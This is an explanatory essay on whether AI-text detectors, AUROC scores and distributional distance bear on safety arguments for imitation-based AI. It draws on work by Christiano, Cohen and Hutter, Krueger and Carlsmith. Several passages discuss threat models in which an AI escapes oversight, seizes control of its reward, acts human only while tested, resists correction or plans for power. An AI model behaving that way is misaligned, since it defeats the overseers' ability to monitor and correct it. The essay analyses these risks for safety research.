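# Whether detectable differences between AI and human text matter for safety

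## Imitation as a route to safe AI, and what text detectors measure

Imitation-based safety is the idea that an AI system will be safe if it does only what a human would do in its place. People know a good deal about how other people behave, and an AI that imitates people faithfully should stay within the same limits. Its text should also be hard to distinguish from theirs, but software can still distinguish text written by language models from text written by people, often with very few errors.

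Suppose an insurer wants a model to settle small claims, and a vendor says its model is safe because it settles them as an experienced clerk would. A reviewer then runs the model's letters and some clerks' letters through a program that counts only things like dashes, curly quotes, asterisks and line breaks. The program tells the two sets of letters apart almost perfectly. Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues built a real program of this kind in *SurfacePrint* (2026). It averages 0.983 across 17 language models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports scores of 0.943 to 0.997 from four formatting features alone on three collections of scientific writing.

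Whether the reviewer's result counts against the vendor's claim depends on what the imitation was supposed to guarantee and what a number like 0.983 means.

### What an imitation-based design is

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as learning how to act by observing and copying one or more proficient agents. The learning system is the *imitator*, and the person or group it copies is the *demonstrator*. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both as policies, meaning rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. They want the imitator to make events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time.

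The simplest such design is the "copycat" that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes in *Against mimicry*: a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. A user is never literally in a machine's situation, so Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in exactly the machine's format. The copycat predicts those outputs. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't hatch a plan to take over the world unless its user would, and one can see this without understanding much about how the system works inside. (Christiano thinks the approach more sensible than it first appears, but in the end seriously flawed, for a reason that comes up below.)

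A related proposal is to copy human reasoning as well as human output. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research agenda from the AI company Conjecture, aimed for systems that are as safe as humans "for the same reasons" that humans are. Conjecture's test of success was whether these systems could replace the people in any scheme that involves people without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

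### Why some researchers prefer it to maximizing a reward

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which developers give a system a numerical reward for good results and train it to collect as much reward as it can. The reward rarely matches what the developers want. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give examples in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Researchers who rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking got a bizarre gait. Other systems have earned high reward by exploiting errors in a simulator, which is useless outside it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system would probably recognize an incentive to escape human oversight and take control of the process that sets its reward.

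These failures all arise because a reward maximizer has no built-in preference for the ordinary way of doing a task, so training favors any unheard-of action that earns more reward. An imitator's training favors the action the demonstrator would have taken and treats an unheard-of action as an error. This is why Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, hold that regulators can treat imitators differently from long-term planners. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, conclude more cautiously that an agent should be aligned if it imitates aligned human behavior "sufficiently well".

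One version of the idea makes a detector part of the training. In Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human and a machine each attempt the same task, and an evaluator, which is another learning program, guesses which output came from which. If the guess is correct, the evaluator gains a point and the machine loses one; if it is wrong, the reverse happens. The human must complete the task, but tries to do it in a way that looks like the machine's work, so that the machine has something it can copy. Nothing in this game rewards an effect on the outside world. And since the human would be very unlikely to do something catastrophic, an evaluator able to recognize a catastrophic action could use it to identify the machine. This protection is limited, though, because training does not correct a difference that the evaluator misses.

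Leike and colleagues point out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. They doubted that imitation could compete with other methods in the longer term, but thought imitators might serve as research assistants for other alignment work. There are several proposals for getting around this limit. Christiano would have the machine copy a person who already has AI help. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, would have a model predict what humans would produce under conditions that have not yet occurred. Its output could then exceed anything in its training data while staying within what some conceivable human could do. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum comment, argues that a faithful simulation of a good alignment researcher would get faster as hardware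 improves, and that there would be reason to trust it. All of these proposals assume, or at least need, a faithful copy.

### Today's assistants are not pure imitators

Widely used chat assistants start out as something close to imitators. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a language model learns from them to predict the next word. Given the first half of a letter, the resulting base model continues it roughly as the people in its data might have.

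*Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and coding, answers that a program verifies as correct. Both kinds of reward train the model toward a goal other than writing what a person would have written, and imitation was meant to avoid this.

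The change appears in behavior as well as style. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model gave to what each participant did. Post-trained models predicted people less well than their own base models in almost every comparison. The effects were small, averaging between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but among the instruction-tuned models of one family, Qwen, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. All the models had openly available weights, so these results may not apply to the leading commercial systems. Typography shows a similar pattern. With spaces and line breaks removed, Zhang and colleagues' detector averaged 0.771 on five base models and 0.917 on their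 instruction-tuned versions.

Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of developers' effort. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that it was the most expensive stage of post-training for the reasoning models it studied, and predicts that the trend will accelerate. This spending gives little reason to expect a return to imitation, though it doesn't measure how far the models' behavior is from human behavior.

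Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learners with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base model. The penalty limited how far the models moved from imitating people, but post-training still partly undid that imitation. This weakens a vendor's case when it defends an ordinary assistant on the ground that it imitates people.

### What a detector measures

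A *detector* is a person or program that judges whether a sample came from a human or a machine. Many programs give each sample a score, which is higher the more machine-like the sample is. Users of these programs choose the score above which they call a sample machine-made.

*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a detector's scores separate machine text from human text, without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine sample as more machine-like than a random human sample, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 0.983 in the opening case is an AUROC.

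AUROC measures how well a particular detector performs, while total variation distance and KL divergence compare the two sources of text directly. *Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. It runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text. *KL divergence* is the average evidence per sample, in nats, that the text came from one source and not the other. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

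All three can be calculated for a small example. Suppose a human opens messages with "hello" 90% of the time and "hi" 10%, while a model uses "hello" 80% of the time and "hi" 20%.

- The total variation distance is 0.1. The model's chance of writing "hi" is 0.2 and the human's is 0.1, and no other event has a wider gap.
- The best possible AUROC from a single greeting is 0.55. The most a detector can do is rank "hi" as more machine-like. It wins when the machine's greeting is "hi" and the human's is "hello", which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The two greetings match with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and half of that is 0.37. The sum is 0.55.
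- The KL divergence from human to model, written KL(human‖model), is about 0.037 nats. A "hello" carries ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.118 nats of evidence for the human, and a "hi" carries ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.693, which is evidence for the model. Weighting by how often the human uses each gives 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.037.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two sources. Here KL(model‖human) is about 0.044, nearly the same as KL(human‖model). But if the model occasionally used a greeting that the human never uses, KL(model‖human) would be infinite, because a single such greeting would prove that the model wrote the text, while KL(human‖model) could remain tiny. Training a model to predict human text reduces KL(human‖model). The post-training penalty that Cohen and colleagues describe uses the other order, KL(new model‖base model).

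*Residual detectability* means that some detector can still beat chance after developers have tried to make the imitation close. In the greeting example, it is present but weak. A single detector's failure does not rule it out, because another detector might succeed.

None of these quantities measures whether a behavior is good, and a useless behavior can score as the better imitation. In an example from *Against mimicry*, a human stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the human does. If the robot always stacks slowly, it does something the human never does, so the total variation distance is 1 and KL(robot‖human) is infinite. If it always knocks the pile over, the distance falls to 0.95 and the divergence to ln 20, or about 3 nats. By both measures, the robot that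 never stacks the blocks is the better imitator. Christiano considers the copycat flawed for this reason. A machine that can't copy its user exactly no longer comes with the guarantee, and its behavior depends on how it approximates the user.

### Two claims and a further question

People who look at the insurer's case tend to make one of two claims. Some say the program has found only surface differences, in formatting, punctuation or wording, that leave the content and the decision the same and are irrelevant to safety. Others say any reliable detection shows that the imitation is not close, and that the safety argument therefore fails.

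Neither claim addresses whether an imitator that no detector can catch could still act differently from humans where it matters most. The forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* bases its case for safety on a very demanding standard, under which no detector using up to 10^30 computing operations could statistically tell a machine from the person it copies, even over something like a year of that person's life. One commenter objected that a clever system could act human during the test and do as it liked afterward. The author replied that such a system would have failed the test, since the standard covers all circumstances, including when nobody is looking. Another commenter answered that a test takes place before the system's behavior matters.

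## Deciding how close an imitation the safety argument needs

People who disagree about the insurer's case often have different standards of closeness in mind. "The model acts as a clerk would" can mean at least four things. From the most demanding to the least, they are:

1. *Identity.* In every situation, the imitator produces each possible output with the same probability as the demonstrator.
2. *Indistinguishability.* No detector in a named class can tell the two apart over a named range of situations. For instance, no claims manager who reads the letters on paper can beat chance on ordinary motor claims.
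3. *Containment.* The imitator does nothing that the demonstrator would not do, though it may do some things more or less often.
4. *Harmless difference.* The imitator may do things that no demonstrator would do, but its differences from the demonstrator are never catastrophic.

Only identity guarantees all the other standards. Indistinguishability doesn't guarantee containment, because a detector can miss a rare act. Containment doesn't guarantee harmless difference, because doing something humans do, but far more often, can be disastrous. Suppose a tired clerk forgets to check the bank account on one claim in 10,000, and the model skips the check every time. The model only makes a mistake that clerks sometimes make, but it makes it so often that a fraudster could empty the fund.

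Containment also depends on how finely one describes an act. Christiano's slow robot does something new if the act is "stacks the blocks in ten seconds", but not if the act is "stacks the blocks". Similarly, a system that types asterisks around a heading does something a clerk might never do, but only if the formatting counts as part of the act. A safety argument needs to describe acts at the level of decisions, such as paying, refusing, deleting a record or writing to the police. Containment at this level is the guarantee that attracted Christiano to the copycat.

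### What a detection result can refute

If the model and the clerks wrote about the same claims, and a detector tells their texts apart more often than luck would explain, then the two distributions differ and the imitation is not exact. This is true whether the detector relied on the use of dashes or on the decisions in the texts.

Whether the result refutes indistinguishability depends on which detectors the claim covers. If a program detects AI text by counting curly quotes, the text may still be indistinguishable to a claims manager reading on paper, but the vendor can't say that it is indistinguishable to all software. The vendor therefore has to name the class of detectors before the test, or it could exclude whichever one succeeds. The forum standard of 10^30 computing operations includes programs that count punctuation, so a model fails it if such a program can detect its text.

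A detector's score alone can't refute containment. In the greeting example, the human and the model both write "hello" and "hi", but at different rates. Given hundreds of greetings from each, a detector could tell the two apart almost perfectly, even though neither wrote anything the other wouldn't. To refute containment, a reviewer needs to find an act that no clerk would commit. A detector might help by flagging odd cases, but someone then has to examine each one and judge what the model did.

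Refuting the claim that the differences are harmless requires an example of a catastrophic act, or of a pattern of acts that adds up to a catastrophe. A high detection score doesn't show that such an example exists, and a score of 0.5 doesn't rule one out, because an act too rare to appear in the sample doesn't affect the score.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument

The best-developed case for the safety of imitators is the one that Cohen and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Its core is short:

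1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, that person would very probably not accept human extinction.
3. So an imitator that took total control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a human.
4. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from humans, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well.
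5. So an advanced imitator will probably not cause extinction in this way.

Cohen and Hutter use this argument to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a catastrophe. Since the training aims at a safe target, they say, that person should make every step of the story plausible. They then examine six such stories and reject each one.

The first three steps require the imitator to match humans closely only on catastrophic acts. They would still hold if it used ten times as many dashes as any human. Step 4, however, moves from imitating well in general to imitating well in one particular kind of situation. Training rewards accuracy on the data that developers have, and those data contain no record of a person turning down an easy chance to rule the world. The argument therefore needs the imitator to extend what it has learned about people to that case. It may be fairly safe to assume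 that it will for something as crude as a seizure of power, but general accuracy doesn't establish this.

The historical premise is also weaker than it looks. Nobody has gained total control partly because nobody has been able to, so history is little evidence of what people would do if it were easy. Some would surely try. The argument then depends mostly on step 2, which probably holds, since a person who wants to rule usually wants people to rule over. But step 2 protects only against extinction, and an imitator could become a tyrant while still imitating some humans quite well.

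A detection result bears on step 4 of this argument. If a program can still find differences that training should have removed, the push toward indistinguishability is incomplete. How much this matters depends on where the differences came from. If they came from post-training, as much of a chat assistant's typography seems to, they are mostly a sign that its developers went on to train it for something other than imitation, and Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover such an assistant. But Zhang and colleagues' detector also beat chance on base models, so the push toward indistinguishability was incomplete even before post-training.

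Unfamiliar situations also make it hard to get containment out of training. In such a situation, even an ideal predictor can't be certain what the human will do. Cohen and colleagues point out that it must therefore give meaningful probability to many acts the human would never take, because it can't rule them out. If it chooses its actions by drawing from its own predictions, it will sometimes take one of these acts. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee containment in the situations where people would most like a guarantee. Any system that developers hold close to the predictor has the same problem, since the predictor only approximates the human. Cohen and colleagues would replace the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", using an imitator that requests help when it is uncertain. That imitator has useful guarantees in theory, but nobody can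 yet run it without approximations.

### "It is only style"

With the four claims apart, it is easier to see what goes wrong in the two common reactions. The dismissive one, written out, has three premises:

1. The detector tells the model's letters from the clerks' letters by formatting, punctuation and wording.
2. These cues exhaust the differences between the model and the clerks.
3. Differences of this kind leave every decision the same.
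4. Therefore the model decides as the clerks do, and the detection is irrelevant to safety.

A reviewer can check Premise 1 by finding out what the detector uses. Premise 3 is true by definition for surface differences, but some differences in wording are not surface differences. For example, leaving the right of appeal out of a refusal letter changes what the customer is likely to do.

Premise 2 is the weak one. A detector that can separate two piles of letters by their dashes doesn't need any other difference, and a program that counts only punctuation couldn't use one. Suppose two models punctuate identically, but one decides every claim as the clerks would and the other refuses every claim above a certain sum. The punctuation counter would give both the same score, so its success in separating the piles doesn't show whether they differ in anything else.

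Premise 2 may also be false for ordinary assistants, because the post-training that seems to leave a typographic mark also made models slightly worse at predicting people in Binz and colleagues' comparison. A harmless mark can share a cause with a difference in behavior, much as a foreign accent is harmless but suggests that the speaker learned different road rules. This evidence is weak, but it is enough reason not to assume that post-training changed nothing else when the only visible difference is in the dashes.

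A modest version of the argument still holds. If the detector used only typography, its result gives little direct evidence about whether the model decides differently from a human.

### "Any detection refutes the argument"

The alarmed reaction has three premises as well:

1. The vendor says the model is safe because it acts as a clerk would.
2. This reasoning works only if the model's distribution is identical to the clerks'.
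3. Reliable detection shows that the distributions differ.
4. Therefore the vendor's safety argument fails.

Premise 3 holds if the test was fair, but premise 2 doesn't hold because it assumes that an imitation must be identical to the original to be safe. Neither Cohen and Hutter's argument nor ordinary practice requires that. The insurer could probably tell some of its own clerks apart by their punctuation, but that difference alone wouldn't make it unsafe for one clerk to take over another's claims.

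But the detection does leave the vendor with the burden of proof. If the model were identical to the clerks, the vendor could infer its behavior in every situation from theirs alone. Once a detector has shown that they differ, the vendor has to explain why the remaining differences don't affect the decisions that matter, which it may or may not be able to do.

### A planner that is almost human

A small error in imitation could matter a great deal if it affects how a model plans. David Krueger's 2019 forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes how this could happen. Human decisions come partly from planning. A flexible model that learns to imitate them, and that is biased toward simple explanations, should learn something close to the planning process behind them, but probably not an exact copy. In Krueger's example, a person plans only so far ahead, or wants only so much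 of anything, and the model learns the planning without the limit. The model might then seek power as a means to its ends, even though the person never would. Krueger was far from certain of this, and the post allows that mistakes in imitation "may be relatively harmless" and that the approximation may be good enough.

A commenter whom another participant calls Jessica replied with an argument that depends on a specified class of detectors, given specified information, being unable to tell the imitator from the human. If the human accepts correction from overseers and the imitator doesn't, their actions will differ, and a discriminator (a detector that takes part in the training) could tell. For example, a person might be able to take over an AI lab by force, but never does so in the training data. Even a simple discriminator could infer that this person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation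 either. Jessica admitted that subtler ways of taking control would be harder to catch. For those, the discriminator should be at least as capable as the imitator and able to inspect its internal states, on the theory that noticing a bad plan is no harder than thinking of one.

Krueger disagreed with the framing, replying that it wasn't realistic to imagine "indistinguishable imitation" with an idealized discriminator. He thought it might become possible one day but didn't expect it by any particular date, and he was concerned with the systems people might actually build in the coming decades.

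Today's detection results support Krueger's factual claim, since even a program that counts punctuation can tell some models' text from human text. But Jessica needed to know whether a discriminator would notice a plan to resist correction, and the ability to spot dashes is not evidence of that.

Krueger and Cohen discussed this again in another forum thread, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Krueger said the danger was superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning with all its shortcuts. Cohen answered that a good predictor would quickly reject the hypothesis that people plan this way, because a person who did would, for most goals, have tried to take over the world, and the people in the data haven't. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but wasn't sure how decisive it was. A neural network that learns in jumps, he thought, might discover planning in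 general before it learned the human restrictions on it, and there could be "a dangerous window of time" in between.

Cohen and Hutter later added that a predictor has to fit all of its data. A model on which people act like people in most contexts, but like perfect optimizers in a few special ones, would be oddly complicated. And if a slightly different model fits the data better, an advanced learner will probably find it. This reply seems strong for a well-trained imitator that has seen a wide range of human behavior. It is less reassuring for one still in Krueger's window, or one whose data don't show where human limits are. An imitator in the window would also be a worse imitation, so remaining detectable differences could in principle be a warning sign. Typographic differences are a poor one, since a model might learn to plan like a human long before it learns to punctuate like one,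 or the other way round.

Another participant in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread asked how a predictor could focus on the parts of a person that matter, such as values and strategic reasoning, rather than on irrelevant quirks. Training for prediction alone penalizes errors about cruelty, like errors about commas, only by how much they worsen the predictions. Cohen thought moderate errors about values would be tolerable, because a model of a human as completely indifferent to human life would be wildly inaccurate. On his argument, an imitation could contain many detectable errors and still be harmless.

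### Safe without being human-like

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025, in the eighth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that a safe AI need not fully resemble a human. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, and that such drives in a powerful system lead to disaster. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that AIs will have such drives but doubts that disaster follows.

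His reason concerns the kind of motive the AI has. If an AI pursued a long-term goal with unlimited power, a small flaw in the goal could ruin everything, so the goal would have to be exactly right. Carlsmith would aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI would filter its actions by checking whether each is of the forbidden kind and rejecting those that are, even when they would serve some goal of its own.

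Carlsmith compares an AI that has the human concept of honesty, which keeps it from lying its way to power, with one that has a slightly different concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI isn't fully human-like, but it could be just as safe if the two concepts don't differ in the dangerous cases it meets in practice. People's ideas of honesty differ too, and one can still trust two people who would disagree about some far-fetched example. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human, but they recognize cats well enough to be useful, including in pictures unlike those they learned from.

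Detecting a difference between AI and human text does not refute this view, because it does not assume that the AI is like a human. But the view gives up some of the predictability that made imitation attractive. Carlsmith concedes that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is for humans to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. He also calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. A vendor who says that only catastrophic differences matter may well be right, but can no longer expect none solely because the AI resembles clerks. The vendor needs other evidence, such as tests on the dangerous cases.

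Carlsmith returned to the subject in a December 2025 talk, speaking for himself although he had by then joined the AI company Anthropic. He said nobody has given a good argument that an AI must be exactly right to accept correction, comparable to the old argument that an all-powerful AI must have exactly the right values. An audience member objected that capable systems will search for unusual options, and that two agents who agree about everyday cases can disagree badly about the strange options a search turns up. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason for fear. A filter that sorts everyday actions well may fail when a system searches for actions the filter misjudges. He hoped that a motive to reject certain actions would withstand such a search better than a goal to maximize, but he didn't claim to have shown it.

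How closely the insurer's model must imitate a human therefore depends on its job. Some odd habits are tolerable in a model that chooses between "pay" and "refuse" on routine claims. If the same model can devise its own ways of cutting costs, an odd idea of what counts as a fair refusal could do far more harm.

### Predicting a person and being one

An imitator whose output is perfectly human may still work quite differently inside. Yudkowsky makes this point about language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write such a list by picking primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow, which is far harder for large numbers.

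Human mistakes show the same gap. A person makes them, but a predictor has to work out which ones the person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can correctly guess the errors of the person she plays without necessarily being as error-prone herself. He concludes that, because the two tasks differ, it would be surprising if a system trained on prediction ended up thinking as humans do.

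Some readers objected to his claim that the prediction task is *harder* than being a human. One said that being a human also has no upper limit, since cleverer people do better at it, and that the conclusion about different thinking requires only that the tasks differ. The reader also thought the topic was becoming less relevant, because developers now add synthetic data and reinforcement learning to plain prediction. These objections don't refute the narrower point that matching a person's output doesn't require matching the process that produced it.

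A comparison of outputs can't establish that a system behaves as it does for the same reasons a human would, however well the outputs match. This counts against any proposal, such as Conjecture's, to build systems that are safe for the same reasons humans are. It also means people can't take comfort from human limits. A clerk can't design a brilliant fraud, and an imitator of that clerk shouldn't produce one, but the imitator might be able to and merely be predicting that the clerk couldn't.

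Whether hidden ability is dangerous is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky has argued that a system that can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter agree, but deny that this makes the system dangerous. The system only has to simulate human planning, which they describe as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality". And a plan computed inside a predictor is only an intermediate result, which the system doesn't need to carry out in order to predict people. If the simulated person is working out which emails to send to get some computers built, the plan leads to computers only if something sends the emails.

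They use a similar argument against the fear that a model might conquer the world by continuing a story about an AI that does so. A human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation would describe a conquest that works only in the story. This is an example of containment, in which the imitator writes only what the author could have written, even if it could write other things. In Yudkowsky's terms, the actress is harmless as long as she stays in character. A detector can check the text the model has produced so far, but it can't establish that the model will never stop imitating the author.

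### Failings that a perfect copy would keep

All four claims compare the imitator with a human, which is reassuring only if the human would behave well. A commenter in *Just Imitate Humans?*, crediting another user, shminux, raised the concern that humans are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them wouldn't be either. A closer imitation doesn't solve this problem, because even an exact copy of a person would panic when that person would.

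An imitator could easily end up in such circumstances under the proposal in that thread. The plan was to record a group of people in a house as they respond to things on a computer, learn their policy, and then run many copies of it much faster than people think, in the hope that the copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. No demonstrator has ever thought that fast, lived among copies of themselves, or had a task that large. Carlsmith observes that human-likeness could be good or bad, because a human in an AI's position would be in a very abnormal situation. He is no happier about a human having absolute power over the universe than about a machine having it.

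In Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the demonstrators (the people whom the system imitates) need to be trustworthy only in avoiding the particular bad outcomes that the designers want to prevent. This is more realistic than requiring them to be trustworthy in every respect, but somebody has to name those outcomes and then find out whether the demonstrators avoid them under the conditions in which the system will work.

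The insurer could face a smaller version of this problem. After a great storm, clerks with thousands of claims to process might stop checking for fraud, or start refusing anything complicated. A perfect imitator would do the same, and every detector would score 0.5. If the model kept checking for fraud after the clerks had stopped, a detector might well detect the difference, even though the model would be doing the job better than the clerks.

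## Reading a detection score

A score such as 0.983 describes how well one detector did on one set of texts. The insurer's reviewer wants to know how much the model's writing differs from the clerks'. The score puts a lower limit on that difference, but the limit is easy to misread unless the reviewer knows how much text the detector had, who or what judged it, and where the human text came from.

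### From a score to a distance

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text caps the AUROC of every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from limits on two rates. At a given cutoff, the detection rate is the share of machine texts the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts it flags. Flagging a text is an event, so by the definition of TV the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves. The highest curve these limits allow starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV,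 so the area below is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula.

A reviewer has the score and wants the distance, so the useful version is the inverse:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 from just five yes-or-no formatting tests, which implies a distance of at least 0.29. Their full detector's 0.983 implies a distance of at least 0.82, meaning that one source produces some class of texts at least 82 percentage points more often than the other. That class might include 90% of the models' texts and 8% of the human ones.

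The true distance can be larger than this minimum. In the greeting example, the distance was 0.1, but the formula gives a minimum of only 0.05 from the best possible AUROC, 0.55. The formula is exact only in extreme cases, such as one Sadasivan and colleagues construct, where the model sometimes writes texts no human would write and never writes the texts humans write most often. A low score sets no upper limit on the distance.

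The minimum distance applies only to the texts tested. Zhang and colleagues used Reddit posts, stories and answers to technical questions, so the distance between AI and human claims letters could be smaller or larger. A distance of 0.82 can also come entirely from asterisks and line breaks, while an act that occurs once in a million cases adds at most a millionth to the distance.

For some uses, even a large distance isn't enough. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a plagiarism checker that should catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones. No detector can do this unless the distance is at least 0.89, the difference between those two rates.

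### With enough text, any difference shows

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models came closer to human writing. This assumes that models mimic people, which post-trained assistants mostly don't. Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 0.902 on the oldest model they tested and 0.998 on the newest. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that the cap on detection is less restrictive than it looks because it applies to a single sample. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts.

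With n independent samples from the same source, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections. For large n it is roughly

1 − e^(−Cn)

where C, the *Chernoff information*, is a constant that is positive unless the two sources are identical. The distance therefore approaches 1 exponentially, and any difference at all becomes detectable in the end. In the greeting example, about 130 greetings are enough for an AUROC of 0.99.

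Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text. When they gave a simple word-counting classifier two samples from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Doubling the evidence would normally raise it less, to about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, so something else about the paired data probably helped. Even so, a second sample clearly makes detection easier.

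Suppose that a human uses one dash per 1,000 words, a model uses 1.2, and their writing is otherwise identical. A detector that counts the dashes in a single 1,000-word text has an AUROC of about 0.55, which is close to useless. In 300,000 words, the human will use about 300 dashes and the model about 360. If the dashes fall independently, the standard deviations of these totals are about 17 and 19. A cutoff at 329 therefore misclassifies each writer about 5% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.99. An insurer whose letters run to 300 words would need a thousand letters to reach this length, perhaps a few weeks' work for a busy office. A reviewer could then truthfully report that software reliably distinguishes the model from the clerk, even though the only difference between them is inconsequential.

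"Reliable detection" therefore means little without the sample size. An AUROC of 0.99 shows a large difference if it comes from one letter, but may show a trivial one if it comes from a thousand. The forum standard, under which no detector may tell a machine from a particular person over a year of that person's life, has the same problem. A year probably contains millions of words, and few people punctuate consistently enough to match themselves from one year to the next.

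No simple rule gives the number of samples a given distance requires. Chakraborty and colleagues give a number that grows as 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the samples. (*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, calls this growth exponential but prints the same formula.) The 1/TV² figure is best treated as a worst case, which occurs when a feature is common and noisy, like a coin that lands heads slightly too often. Dashes are rare, so their count fluctuates much less, and a small excess can be detected in fewer words. In the dash example, the distance per word is 0.0002, so 1/TV² is 25 million words, some 80 times more than the detector needs.

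Sadasivan and colleagues object that the samples are often not independent, since sentences in one document resemble each other. They also object that a teacher can't ask a student for many extra essays. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers dependent samples and reaches the same conclusion, but it requires more samples. The insurer is in a better position than the teacher because it has years of letters on file. But if three clerks wrote all of them, a detector may learn those clerks' habits, and collecting more of their letters won't fix that.

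### Different judges, different verdicts

In a Turing test, the detector is a person who chats by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two such experiments, one with undergraduates at UC San Diego and one with paid online participants. Each interrogator held the two conversations side by side for five minutes and then chose which partner was human. In the main condition, Jones and Bergen used a *persona prompt* to instruct the model to play an introverted, nerdy student who knew internet culture well.

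Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with this prompt and 36% of the time without it. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time with the prompt and 38% without it. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of the version published in 2026, nearly 500 people took part, and the models also passed as human in a replication with 15-minute conversations.

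So changing the instructions was enough to turn a model that people usually identified as AI into one they usually took for human. A detection result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and it may no longer hold if the vendor changes that prompt after the reviewer's test.

GPT-4.5 with the persona was distinguishable from a human. If it hadn't been, interrogators would have picked it as the human half the time. Choosing between one human and one machine is the task that AUROC measures, so the interrogators scored 0.27, and reversing all their verdicts would have given 0.73. By the formula, the distance is therefore at least 0.26. The interrogators noticed real differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them, perhaps because the model fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did.

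Software did much better on the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) had automated judges pick the human in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from this research. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, GPT-5.5 in 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, in 89%. GPTZero's result implies a distance of at least about 0.54 between the two sources, but anyone relying on the interrogators' verdicts would have thought them nearly identical.

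The persona lowered the interrogators' accuracy from 69% to 40% and Opus 4.6's from 96% to 59%, but it hardly affected GPTZero's. However, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model, whereas Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA correctly every time. Hager and colleagues also warn that the best judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on such models' output.

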